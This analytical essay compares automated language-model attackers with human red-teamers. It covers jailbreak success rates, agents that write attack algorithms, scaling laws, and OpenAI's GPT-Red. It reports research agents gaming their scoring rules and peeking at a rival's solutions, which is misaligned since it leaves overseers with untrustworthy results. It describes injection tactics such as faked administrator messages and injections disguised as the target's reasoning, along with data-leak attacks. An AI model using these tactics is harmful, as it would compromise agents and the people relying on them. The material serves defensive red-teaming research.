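| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

Four attackers with ten turns each broke two of the 70 requests on Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, and 63 on DeepSeek-V3, the weakest, a gap of 87 percentage points. Results varied so much by target that the overall rate is a poor guide to how these attackers would do against any particular system.

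The attackers differed nearly as much. For 90% of requests, DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target. The figure was 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, or mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped once it recognized that it had succeeded, citing safety concerns. An attacker's success can therefore depend as much on its own safety training and reliability as on its intelligence.

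Hagendorff and colleagues ran two checks on what made the attacks succeed. When they sent the requests directly, at most 4.3% earned the top score on any target, so the conversations clearly mattered. They then gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, and tested it on ten of the requests. Only four of 900 replies received the top score, and the researchers concluded that reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

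That conclusion seems too strong. The check used one non-reasoning model and a small sample of requests. DeepSeek-V3's conversations also had a higher average harm score (0.89) than those of Qwen3 235B (0.55), which does reason. And AutoDAN-Turbo achieved high success rates on several older targets with non-reasoning attackers. A more cautious reading is that reasoning helps a model without stored strategies carry out a plan over many turns.

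The attackers also had more help than the simple setup suggests. Hagendorff and colleagues found that the models mostly used the persuasive tactics listed in their instructions, with little added creativity. The researchers had refined those instructions through extensive pretesting, so experts did part of the work in advance, although someone who copies the finished instructions needs no expertise and only ordinary access to two models.

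A simple defense had a large effect. The researchers appended a reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if the conversation had asked for or escalated toward harm. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker on ten requests, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply. But the test was static, since nobody revised the attacker's instructions to deal with the reminder. Prompt Sandwiching, which also adds text after the untrusted input, failed 95% of the time once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack to it.

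Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models makes it easier to break earlier ones. Their experiment covers only one point in time, so it can't establish such a trend. Other researchers have tried to measure it with scaling laws.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) automates a different part of the job. In this work, which first appeared in March 2026, a coding agent doesn't write any attack text. It writes and tests the program that searches for the text. The researchers, from the training program MATS, Imperial College London and several institutes in Tübingen, started from gradient methods such as GCG, which adjust a short string in the model's input to reduce a quantity called the loss:

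loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ | input, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens the attacker wants the model to produce, and p is the probability the model gives to each one, given the input and the preceding tokens. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to produce exactly that output. The calculation requires white-box access.

The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 published attack methods. In each round, it read earlier results, wrote a new variant, ran it under a fixed computing budget and examined the outcome. It did this about 100 times in each experiment. The researchers then tested the best variants on material the agent hadn't seen.

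One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI used as a safety classifier. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, the best published method got the classifier to label 48% as safe. Two independent runs of the agent produced methods that reached 75% and 80%. A jailbreak also requires getting an answer from the model behind the classifier, which may still refuse.

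The other target was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. This time, the agent developed its methods on three small, unrelated models by trying to force them to output random strings of tokens. It never worked on the target or on prompt injection. Its best method succeeded on all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. The best published method succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings. The attack only had to make the model print one harmless word, which is an easier goal to define than making an agent take a damaging action.

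Nasr and colleagues' search program, which doesn't need gradients, had already reached 96% against this defense in 2025, compared with *Claudini*'s 82%, though on different tasks. *Claudini* therefore shows a large improvement only among gradient-based attacks, which Nasr and colleagues considered unreliable on text.

The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. When the researchers replaced the library of 33 methods with GCG alone, the lowest loss that Opus 4.6 reached on its practice task rose from 0.12 to 2.12. For GPT-5.5, it rose from 1.06 to 6.03. These figures measure loss, not attack success, so we can't tell from them how many successful attacks the library added. Even without the library, the agents had internet access, which Opus 4.6 used to find another published method.

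Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and tuning their settings. The few new ideas mainly helped a search escape when it had stopped improving. The researchers report no fundamentally new algorithm, but they suspect this is partly due to their setup, which required the agent to complete a full attack run to test each idea. Recombination still easily beat conventional tuning software, which ran 100 trials on each of 25 methods. The agent had passed the software's best result by its sixth experiment.

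The agents also needed some supervision. Late in one run, Opus 4.6 stopped improving its algorithm and started gaming the scoring, for example by using a longer string than the rules allowed. Its score improved on the practice request but not on new ones. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that satisfied the practice task without producing a better attack, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked at a rival agent's solutions, and the researchers had to restore the experiment to an earlier point.

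Once an agent has written the algorithm, running it probably takes little compute. The largest attacks had a budget of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each, which would take one high-end AI chip about 40 minutes at a plausible rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The main obstacle is access to the model's weights, which matters more for an outsider attacking a commercial service than for developers testing their own systems or for attacks on open models.

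*Claudini* does compare an AI with 33 published human-designed algorithms, but it removes their jailbreak-specific features. It also doesn't include a human researcher with the same library, computing budget and 100 experiments, so we don't know how well a skilled person would have done with those resources.

### How hard the targets were

Success rates on the most resistant target in each study give a more sobering picture than the averages.

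| Attacker | Most resistant target | Success rate | Protection beyond the model's own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Claude 2.1 | 1.6% | None in the main tests |
| AutoDAN-Turbo with beam search | o4-mini | 33.7% | None |
| AutoRedTeamer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | None on this target |
| Four reasoning models | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% | None |
| *Claudini* | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 80% | The target is itself a safeguard |

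Only the attacker with white-box access scored high. These targets also all date from 2025 or earlier, and none combined safety training, classifiers and account monitoring the way a current commercial system may.

These gains cannot simply be added to the results of the 2025 comparison. An extra 26 points would have put the search program of Nasr and colleagues well ahead of the best individual, whom it trailed only narrowly, but AutoRedTeamer's memory produced that gain across all the requests in its test, many of them easy. The search program had already broken the easier scenarios, and the nine it failed to break might have resisted an attacker with a memory too. The program also learned from its own failures within each scenario, so its score probably already included some of the benefit of memory.

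People can use these aids too. Participants in the 2025 competition apparently reused attacks from one challenge to the next. An expert with the help of AutoDAN-Turbo's library or a reasoning model would be a stronger opponent than one working alone.

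## Can the crossover be predicted from scaling trends?

The models that run automated attackers improve every few months, so researchers have looked for regular patterns in how attack success grows. A reliable pattern might help them predict when automated attackers will overtake people. They have mainly studied how success changes with the attacker's capability relative to the target's, and how it changes with the number of attempts.

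### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models with automated attacks that mimic human red-teamers. The first version, titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs across different model families and sizes.

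Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers, and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They used these results to derive a formula that predicts an attacker's success against a given target from the capability gap between the two.

A simple curve shows what such a relationship implies. Suppose the gap is the attacker's capability minus the target's, each new generation of models is one unit more capable than the last, and

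ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × gap)).

On this invented curve, an attacker one unit ahead of its target succeeds 88% of the time, an equally capable one 50%, and one a unit behind 12%. We can use the curve to compare a person whose skill stays at level 0 with a program that is always one generation behind its target.

| Target's level | Person at level 0 | Program one level below the target |
|---|---|---|
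| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% |

The program overtakes the person even though its success rate never rises. A developer that attacks its newest model with an equally capable one would have a higher success rate, 50% in every generation.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attackers whose capability is fixed, such as humans, may become ineffective. If human skill stays the same while targets and model attackers both improve, people should eventually fall behind.

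Lower success rates wouldn't necessarily mean less danger, because a jailbreak of a stronger model can be more useful to the attacker. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. When jailbroken, the small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%.

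### Does the argument apply to people?

All the attackers in the experiment were models, so applying the formula to people requires placing them on the capability scale. General knowledge is a poor guide. If it determined their place, their attacks should already have been failing by 2025, when leading models could answer exam questions in more subjects than almost any individual. But participants in that year's prompt-injection competition still broke every challenge.

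Attacking probably takes narrower skills. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with scores on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. Understanding people may help an attacker, though a correlation can't establish that. Reliability matters too. In experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, Qwen3 235B did badly partly because it revealed its tactics.

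The target's capability isn't enough to predict the crossover either. Davies's team took far longer to jailbreak one model on biological misuse than on other harmful categories. Since the model was equally capable in both cases, the difference must have come from its protections. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) cites an earlier study in which larger models resisted human red-teamers better, but that study covered only three model sizes. The same paper notes that even superhuman systems trained by reinforcement learning remain vulnerable to attack. Newer models may therefore be harder for people to attack mainly because developers protect them better, and the extent of that protection depends on what each developer chooses to protect.

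Human skill isn't fixed either, because people get better tools. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes a test by Dreadnode, the company behind Crucible, in which one person used an AI agent to attack Meta's Llama Scout. The person described the goals in plain language, and the agent chose the strategies, ran 674 attacks in roughly three hours and scored the results. As agents like this improve, the people who use them will improve too. The relevant comparison is then between an agent alone and an agent directed by an expert, and we can't predict the result from Panfilov and colleagues' experiment.

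Finally, the targets in the experiment had no classifier safeguards. A classifier may be much less capable than the model it protects, so it isn't clear which of the two capabilities the formula should use. Zhu and colleagues report that one attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded classifiers almost perfectly with almost no loss of the model's abilities. An attacker that can exploit a classifier's mistakes may not need to be as capable as the protected model.

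### A small attacker against a frontier model

Specialized training can also overcome a large capability gap. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write prompt injections against OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6-Terra, using black-box access. In tests on 560 cases where an agent reads material containing an injection, the attacker succeeded in 45.0% of cases within ten attempts, and 18.3% of its individual attempts worked.

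When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker directly on Terra, it never succeeded. Their training method compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that worked, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both a success and a failure is

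1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

If each attempt had a one-in-10,000 chance of success and each group had 16 attempts (again, invented figures), the attacker would learn from only about one group in 600.

Yin and colleagues therefore trained it on easier targets first. It started with GPT-5-nano, moved to GPT-5.6-Luna once it could sometimes break that model, and then to Terra.

| Training sequence | Cases broken on Terra within ten attempts |
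|---|---|
| Terra only | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 45.0% |

All three cases used the same starting model, learning algorithm and training tasks. The result for direct training fits the trend that Panfilov and colleagues found, since a weak attacker never succeeded against a much stronger target. But extrapolating from that result would have badly underestimated what the same small model could learn to do. Better statistics wouldn't have helped, because direct training produced no successes to fit a curve to.

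The attacker's skill also carried over to other models. Without further training, it broke 47.3% of cases on GPT-6-Luna within ten attempts. On Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, it broke 35.5% at first and 82.3% after additional training. A stronger new model may therefore delay such an attacker only until the attacker has trained on it. But the method needs intermediate targets, so a model far more robust than all its predecessors might leave the attacker with nothing to practice on.

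The 45.0% includes cases from the one domain, out of three, that the attacker trained on. In the other two, it broke 45.0% and 31.7% of cases. The experiment had no human attackers, and it used prompt injections, while Panfilov and colleagues studied jailbreaks. The result shows that training can make up for a large capability gap, but not that the small model had reached human level.

### What more attempts can buy

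A program can also improve its results by trying more often. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the attacker sends the same request over and over with random surface changes. For many models, the success rate after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results, and a larger b means extra attempts help more. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of 159 harmful requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The left side of the formula is 0.892 at 100 attempts and 0.248 at 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in attempts divided it by about 3.6, which gives b = ln(3.6) / ln(100), or 0.28.

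With this b, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left side by about 0.53. The curve gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Reaching 99% would take about a billion attempts per request.

Forecasts from scaling trends can work well over a moderate range. In one study, forecasts based on the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at the full budget of 7,200 or 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

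Feng and colleagues derived a similar rule from their model of how vulnerability varies across requests. If an attacker has made n attempts per request, the rule predicts its success after a larger number N:

1 − ASR(N) = (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

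We can apply the rule to the 2025 comparison between people and the search program. After 800 queries per scenario, the program had failed on nine of the 29 scenarios. The table shows how many queries per scenario it would need to match the people, for two possible values of α.

| Goal | α = 0.4 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best individual (75%) | 1,400 | 6,900 |
| Break 28 of the 29 scenarios | 190,000 | 2.8 trillion |

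If the rule held, the program could match the best individual with modestly more queries. Nearly matching the crowd might take 190,000 queries or ten million times as many. Nobody has measured α for this program, and Feng and colleagues warn that each fitted value applies only to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, target and judge.

Even the lower figures may be too optimistic, because the rule assumes independent attempts, while the search program built on its earlier ones and tended to get stuck. Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone relying on such a curve first count how many of the target's N responses are distinct.

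Attempts also differ in how much effort they take. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four kinds of automated attack by the amount of computation they use. Researchers can use this measure to compare a program that makes many attempts with little computation each and one that makes a few with much more, but not to compare either with a person, whose effort would have to be measured in hours or money.

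### Why the curve may not hold for strong defenses

Two studies from 2026 dispute that the power law has a fixed shape. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack on a weak model can succeed much faster than a power law predicts. In their formula, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is roughly proportional to

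k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

This is a power law when μ is zero, but when μ is above zero, the second factor eventually dominates and the unbroken share shrinks exponentially. Halder and colleagues explain that this happens when even the safest requests have some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer. They saw the exponential decline when they attacked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but a stronger OpenAI model still followed the power law under attack.

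*Escaping Alignment* explains the speedup differently. Once an attack has broken nearly every request in a small test set, the average depends mostly on the hardest remaining request, and the chance that any single request survives always falls exponentially with more attempts. A larger test set would postpone the speedup. The paper also finds that the exponent changes even before that point, rising on one model from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred.

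The paper's alternative model has five parameters. Fitted to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one AI model and 1.9 on another. But the experiments covered only open AI models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the five-parameter model doesn't apply to attackers that revise their attacks after each failure, as people and most strong attack programs do.

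Strong defenses also make the crossover harder to predict, because the scaling curve depends on the requests that are hardest to break. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears only if the test set has the right proportion of requests with success rates close to zero. Llama 3 8B didn't follow a power law because the attack broke every request within its budget. A defense that makes most requests nearly impossible to break would also change this proportion, and results from a weakly defended model can't show by how much.

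A defense can also change which requests are hardest. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, requests that were hard to break on one model tended to be hard on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The correlations fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 for a model protected by Circuit Breakers, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues later broke. The defense therefore raised the number of attempts needed by a larger factor for some requests than for others.

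The scenarios that matter most for a forecast are the ones nobody has broken yet, and these provide the least information. Suppose a program makes 800 independent attempts on a defended target and they all fail. The true success rate per attempt could be zero, or it could plausibly be as high as 0.37%, which would give another 800 attempts a 95% chance of at least one success.

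## Did a trained attacker beat people at prompt injection?

OpenAI published a direct comparison of automated and human attackers in July 2026, when it announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to write prompt injections. In a blog post, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded on 13%.

GPT-Red's attacks were clearly far better than the average human attack. But the 13% figure seems to understate what people achieved as a group, and the comparison leaves out the best individual human.

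### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with about as much computing power as it had used for that stage of training recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest published training run devoted to safety. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that hostile attackers can't use its skills.

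The training method is self-play. The assistant that summarizes a user's inbox, from the earlier example, can illustrate the steps in one round:

1. The training software picks a scenario, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender model. Here the defender is the email assistant.
2. The software picks a place where the attacker may insert text and a goal for the attack. Suppose the attacker controls the body of one email and has to make the assistant decline all of Friday's meetings. It also receives some background, such as the user's last message.
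3. The attacker drafts an email, tests it on the defender, looks at what the defender did and revises the draft. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version. The test runs don't count toward its score.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the attack is valid. If the attacker broke the rules, for example by exceeding a length limit, it gets no reward.
5. The software puts the final email in the inbox and lets the defender continue from there.
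6. The attacker earns a reward if the assistant declines the meetings. The defender earns one if it ignores the injection and finishes the summary.
7. The software adjusts the weights of both models to make the rewarded behavior more likely.

Because the defender has to finish the user's task, it can't win by refusing to read email. As the defender learns to resist one kind of injection, the attacker has to find another.

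Wallace and colleagues saw this pattern in a smaller experiment. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't just adapting to its latest opponent. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it practiced on but did worse against others.

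OpenAI made most of the scenarios by converting tasks it used to teach its models ordinary skills, such as browsing the web, handling email and writing code. It can convert new tasks as it adds them. In each scenario, the attacker can change only one result that the defender receives from a tool, or a few files that an outsider could plausibly have edited.

Some of what an attacker learns in self-play is how to exploit weaknesses in the automatic checker. In one exercise, the defender had instructions not to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and that was enough for the checker to record a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. There is less room for this when the violation is a harmful action, such as sending a file to a stranger.

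### Why many defenders help

Automated red-teamers have long struggled to produce varied attacks. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, earlier ones often repeated known strategies or came up with new attacks that didn't work. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow style of attack.

A simple example shows why more defenders help. Suppose three defenders each have a different weakness, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time if it targets the defender's weakness and 10% of the time otherwise. Against one defender, the attacker can succeed 90% of the time by repeating the same attack, so it gains nothing by learning anything else. Against all three, repeating that attack succeeds only 37% of the time on average, while an attacker that first tests each defender to find its weakness still succeeds 90%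 of the time.

In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often didn't work on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its approach to each one, much as a human red-teamer does after reading a few responses.

### The human competition

The human baseline comes from a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

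The competition had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical interface in eight. Dziemian and colleagues left four pilot scenarios out of their main results, so most of the figures below cover the other 37.

In each scenario, participants could read the agent's conversation so far and insert text in one place, such as a product review. They knew which harmful action they had to cause but not which model they were attacking. They saw how the agent responded and could submit promising attacks for scoring.

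To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and hide it from the user. If the email assistant declined Friday's meetings but mentioned this in its summary, the attack failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also met the rules for the reply, so attacks on it succeeded 8.5% of the time overall.

That was the highest rate for any model. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had a rate of 4.8%, and the rates were much lower for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Opus 4.5 (0.5%). OpenAI's models were also among the more resistant. General capability explained little of the variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science benchmark, and across all the models, the correlation between that score and the attack success rate was so weak that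 it could be due to chance. This is another reason to doubt that a capability gap alone can predict who wins.

The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. Most attempts therefore came from people who had practiced a lot. One participant wrote an attack that, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

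Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that people's successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. The search program of Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, usually stopped improving early. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Dziemian's count includes repeated breaks of the same scenario, and participants could reuse attacks that had worked elsewhere.

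The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because participants devise new attacks for the targets they face, as real adversaries do. Such a competition makes a good human baseline as long as the automated attacker is compared with the participants themselves, not just with a sample of the attacks they wrote.

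People had also found one of GPT-Red's attacks, which disguises injected text as the target's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red learned to do this, and attacks of this kind succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI's researchers hadn't seen the approach before, and they credit another team with finding it at about the same time. But participants in the 2025 competition were already faking the agent's reasoning, and this had the highest success rate, 4.3%, of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red probably found the idea independently and developed it much further.

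### What the 84% and the 13% measure

Wallace and colleagues describe both figures as shares of scenarios in the blog post, but as average attack success rates in the paper.

For GPT-Red, these are probably the same thing. In training, it submits one final attack per scenario, and its test runs don't count. If the comparison followed the same procedure, the share of attacks that worked is also the share of scenarios broken. For people, the two measures are far apart, because many participants attacked each scenario many times. The competition's results look very different depending on what we count:

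| Measure of human success | Rate |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all 13 models | 3.2% |
| Successful attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Successful submissions for scoring, all 13 models | 12.8% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% |

The 13% is almost certainly not the share of GPT-5.1 scenarios that at least one participant broke, because the lowest such share for any model was 35%, on Claude Opus 4.5. It also isn't the share of all attempts that worked, because that was no higher than 8.5% for any model. The 12.8% for submissions is close, but it covers all 13 models, so the match may be a coincidence.

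The human score may instead be the share of the test set's original, human-written attacks that worked when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1, including attacks written for other models. This explanation fits the paper better, because Wallace and colleagues describe the test set as a collection of environments that came with human-written attacks. They removed each of these attacks and had a model write a new one.

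The data that OpenAI received make this plausible. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a sample that Dziemian and colleagues selected for a benchmark, 109 successful attacks came from GPT-5.1, 163 from GPT-5 and 957 from four open-weight models. At least half of the attacks on GPT models worked again on the same model, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. If 50% of the GPT-5.1 attacks, 30% of the GPT-5 attacks and 5% of the open-weight attacks worked on GPT-5.1, the average success rate would be about 12%. The 30% and 5% are invented for illustration.

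Whichever explanation is right, the 13% seems to describe an average human attack. The result for GPT-5.5 also suggests this. It had no special training as an attacker, but it did about as well as people when Wallace and colleagues asked it to write a single attack for each scenario without testing it. One untested attempt per scenario would probably not equal the combined efforts of a crowd that had weeks to practice.

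The crowd's success rate on GPT-5.1 was much higher than 13%. Dziemian and colleagues included at most nine attacks per scenario in their sample, so the 109 attacks on GPT-5.1 must come from at least 13 scenarios. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves, which had some of the 37 scenarios. If that wave had 18, for example, people broke at least 72% of them. If GPT-Red did better than the crowd, it was by far less than the headline figures suggest.

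On the other hand, counting every scenario that anyone broke favors people, because a participant needed an attack to work only once, while GPT-Red apparently had to commit to one final attack. If the crowd had broken every scenario, but a typical successful attack worked again only half the time, rerunning one successful attack per scenario once would give a success rate of 50%. By that standard, 84% is impressive. However, participants had little reason to make their attacks reliable, and might have done so if the rules had rewarded it.

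Neither paper reports what share of the GPT-5.1 scenarios the best participant broke. In the 2025 comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the best individual was only slightly ahead of the search program, so a trained attacker would be most likely to show a clear improvement in a comparison with the best participant.

### Queries, feedback and effort

The two sides didn't have the same number of attempts. People made fewer than 9,000 attempts on GPT-5.1, the fewest for any model, because it joined the competition late. GPT-Red had a limited number of test queries per attack, but it could write programs that tried many variations at once. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes it as running far more attacks than any team could by hand. A fair test of skill would compare the two sides after the same number of queries.

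GPT-Red also had better feedback. People saw the agent's response and could ask for a score. GPT-Red could see a full record of what the agent did, comments from models acting as judges and often the probability the agent had given to each word. These probabilities can show which of two failed attacks came closer. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of starting the harmful action with one draft and a 2% chance with another. It will almost always refuse both, so a person will see two similar failures, but an attacker with the probabilities can tell that the second draft is much better. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's access black-box, in the looser sense of the term.

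Feedback can't explain all of GPT-Red's success, because GPT-5.5 used the same test tool and had a lower success rate after the same number of calls. GPT-Red also tended to use the tool more. GPT-5.5 did much better with the tool than when it wrote a single attack. This comparison is cleaner than the one with people, and it shows that both querying the target and specialized training helped.

GPT-Red may have gained experience with its target during training. The competition's scenarios and goals were new to it, but it had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5. These probably included GPT-5.1 or close relatives. People attacked 13 anonymous models and had to work out each one's weaknesses as they went. A fairer test of general skill would use another developer's model that neither side had practiced on.

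GPT-5.1 may also have had different reasoning settings in the two tests. Dziemian and colleagues turned off reasoning for most models, including GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues used roughly the high reasoning setting when they later repeated the exercise on newer models. If GPT-5.1 also had reasoning on in OpenAI's copy, some human attacks that had worked in the competition might have failed there. This probably explains little of the 71-point gap. On Kimi K2, the one model that Dziemian and colleagues tested both ways, turning reasoning on cut the success rate of replayed attacks only from 35% to 30%.

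Cost is even harder to compare. Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes, but that doesn't count the time of hundreds of participants, most of whom won little or nothing. OpenAI spent as much computing power on GPT-Red as on a major stage of training for a commercial model, and it already had GPT-5.5, the test scenarios and the staff. Once trained, GPT-Red can attack new systems at a much lower cost per attack, but an outsider who wanted to break one system could hire a skilled person for far less than it would cost to train an attacker like GPT-Red. OpenAI's Chris Choquette-Choo said that training such an attacker isn't something someone could easily do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*.

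GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target by the time OpenAI ran the comparison. On a different Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder reported attack success rates of up to 92% against rivals of Claude Opus 4.5 such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues had asked developers to switch off any classifiers during the competition, and the mirror that OpenAI used had no system-level protections either. In the same setting, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The 84% is therefore GPT-Red's success rate against one older model without outside safeguards.

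The human results are also dated, since the comparison sets GPT-Red, which started from a 2026 model, against people's performance in 2025. Gray Swan held the competition again in early 2026 and several more times through August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The report also mentions a new prompt-injection contest on agents in commercial use. Returning contestants can learn from earlier rounds, and they now have stronger models to help them.

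Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that their result "does not imply that GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers." People may, for example, find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. The comparison couldn't have detected that advantage, because Gray Swan had already chosen the scenarios, the harmful goals and the places where an attacker could insert text. In practice, much of a red-teamer's work is noticing that an agent reads some source nobody thought to distrust, or that a harmless-looking action could do damage.

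### A vending machine and ten data thefts

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a system in everyday use. Andon Labs had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent called Vendy. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

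GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practice in. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals, using false information that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are in testing.

This shows that GPT-Red's attacks can work outside a benchmark, on an agent that handles real goods and prices. But it is only one agent, and the simulation closely mirrored the real agent. An outsider would have to build such a copy or practice on the live machine, where somebody might notice repeated strange messages. Nobody asked a human red-teamer to attempt the same three goals, so we can't tell from this test whether a person would have found them difficult.

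In another test, GPT-Red had to make Codex, a coding agent running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, leak private data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. It could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what it had learned from one to the others, much like the strategy-learning attackers that keep a library. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red three times and compared it with GPT-5.5, which had the same tools.

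The two models made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red broke harder ones. Specialized training seems to help most where an ordinary model stops making progress, which is also where automated attackers fell behind people in 2025. The test is only weak evidence for this because it had ten scenarios, a small target model and no human participants. However, the comparison on GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern, with both models able to attack and the trained one getting further.

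### Conversations, images and jailbreaks

GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns, on attacks hidden in images and on jailbreaks. Its limited practice with longer conversations could matter a great deal in a contest with people, because most successful human jailbreaks in the 2024 study by Li and colleagues took several turns. Gray Swan's competition didn't test this skill. Participants could insert text only once and couldn't follow up on the agent's response, so the rules suited the kind of attack GPT-Red had practiced most.

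The Next Web reports that human testers still catch problems that GPT-Red misses. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told the site that she expects human expertise to remain very important. Neither statement comes with a count, so we can't tell whether the problems only people catch are a few unusual cases or a large share of the serious ones.

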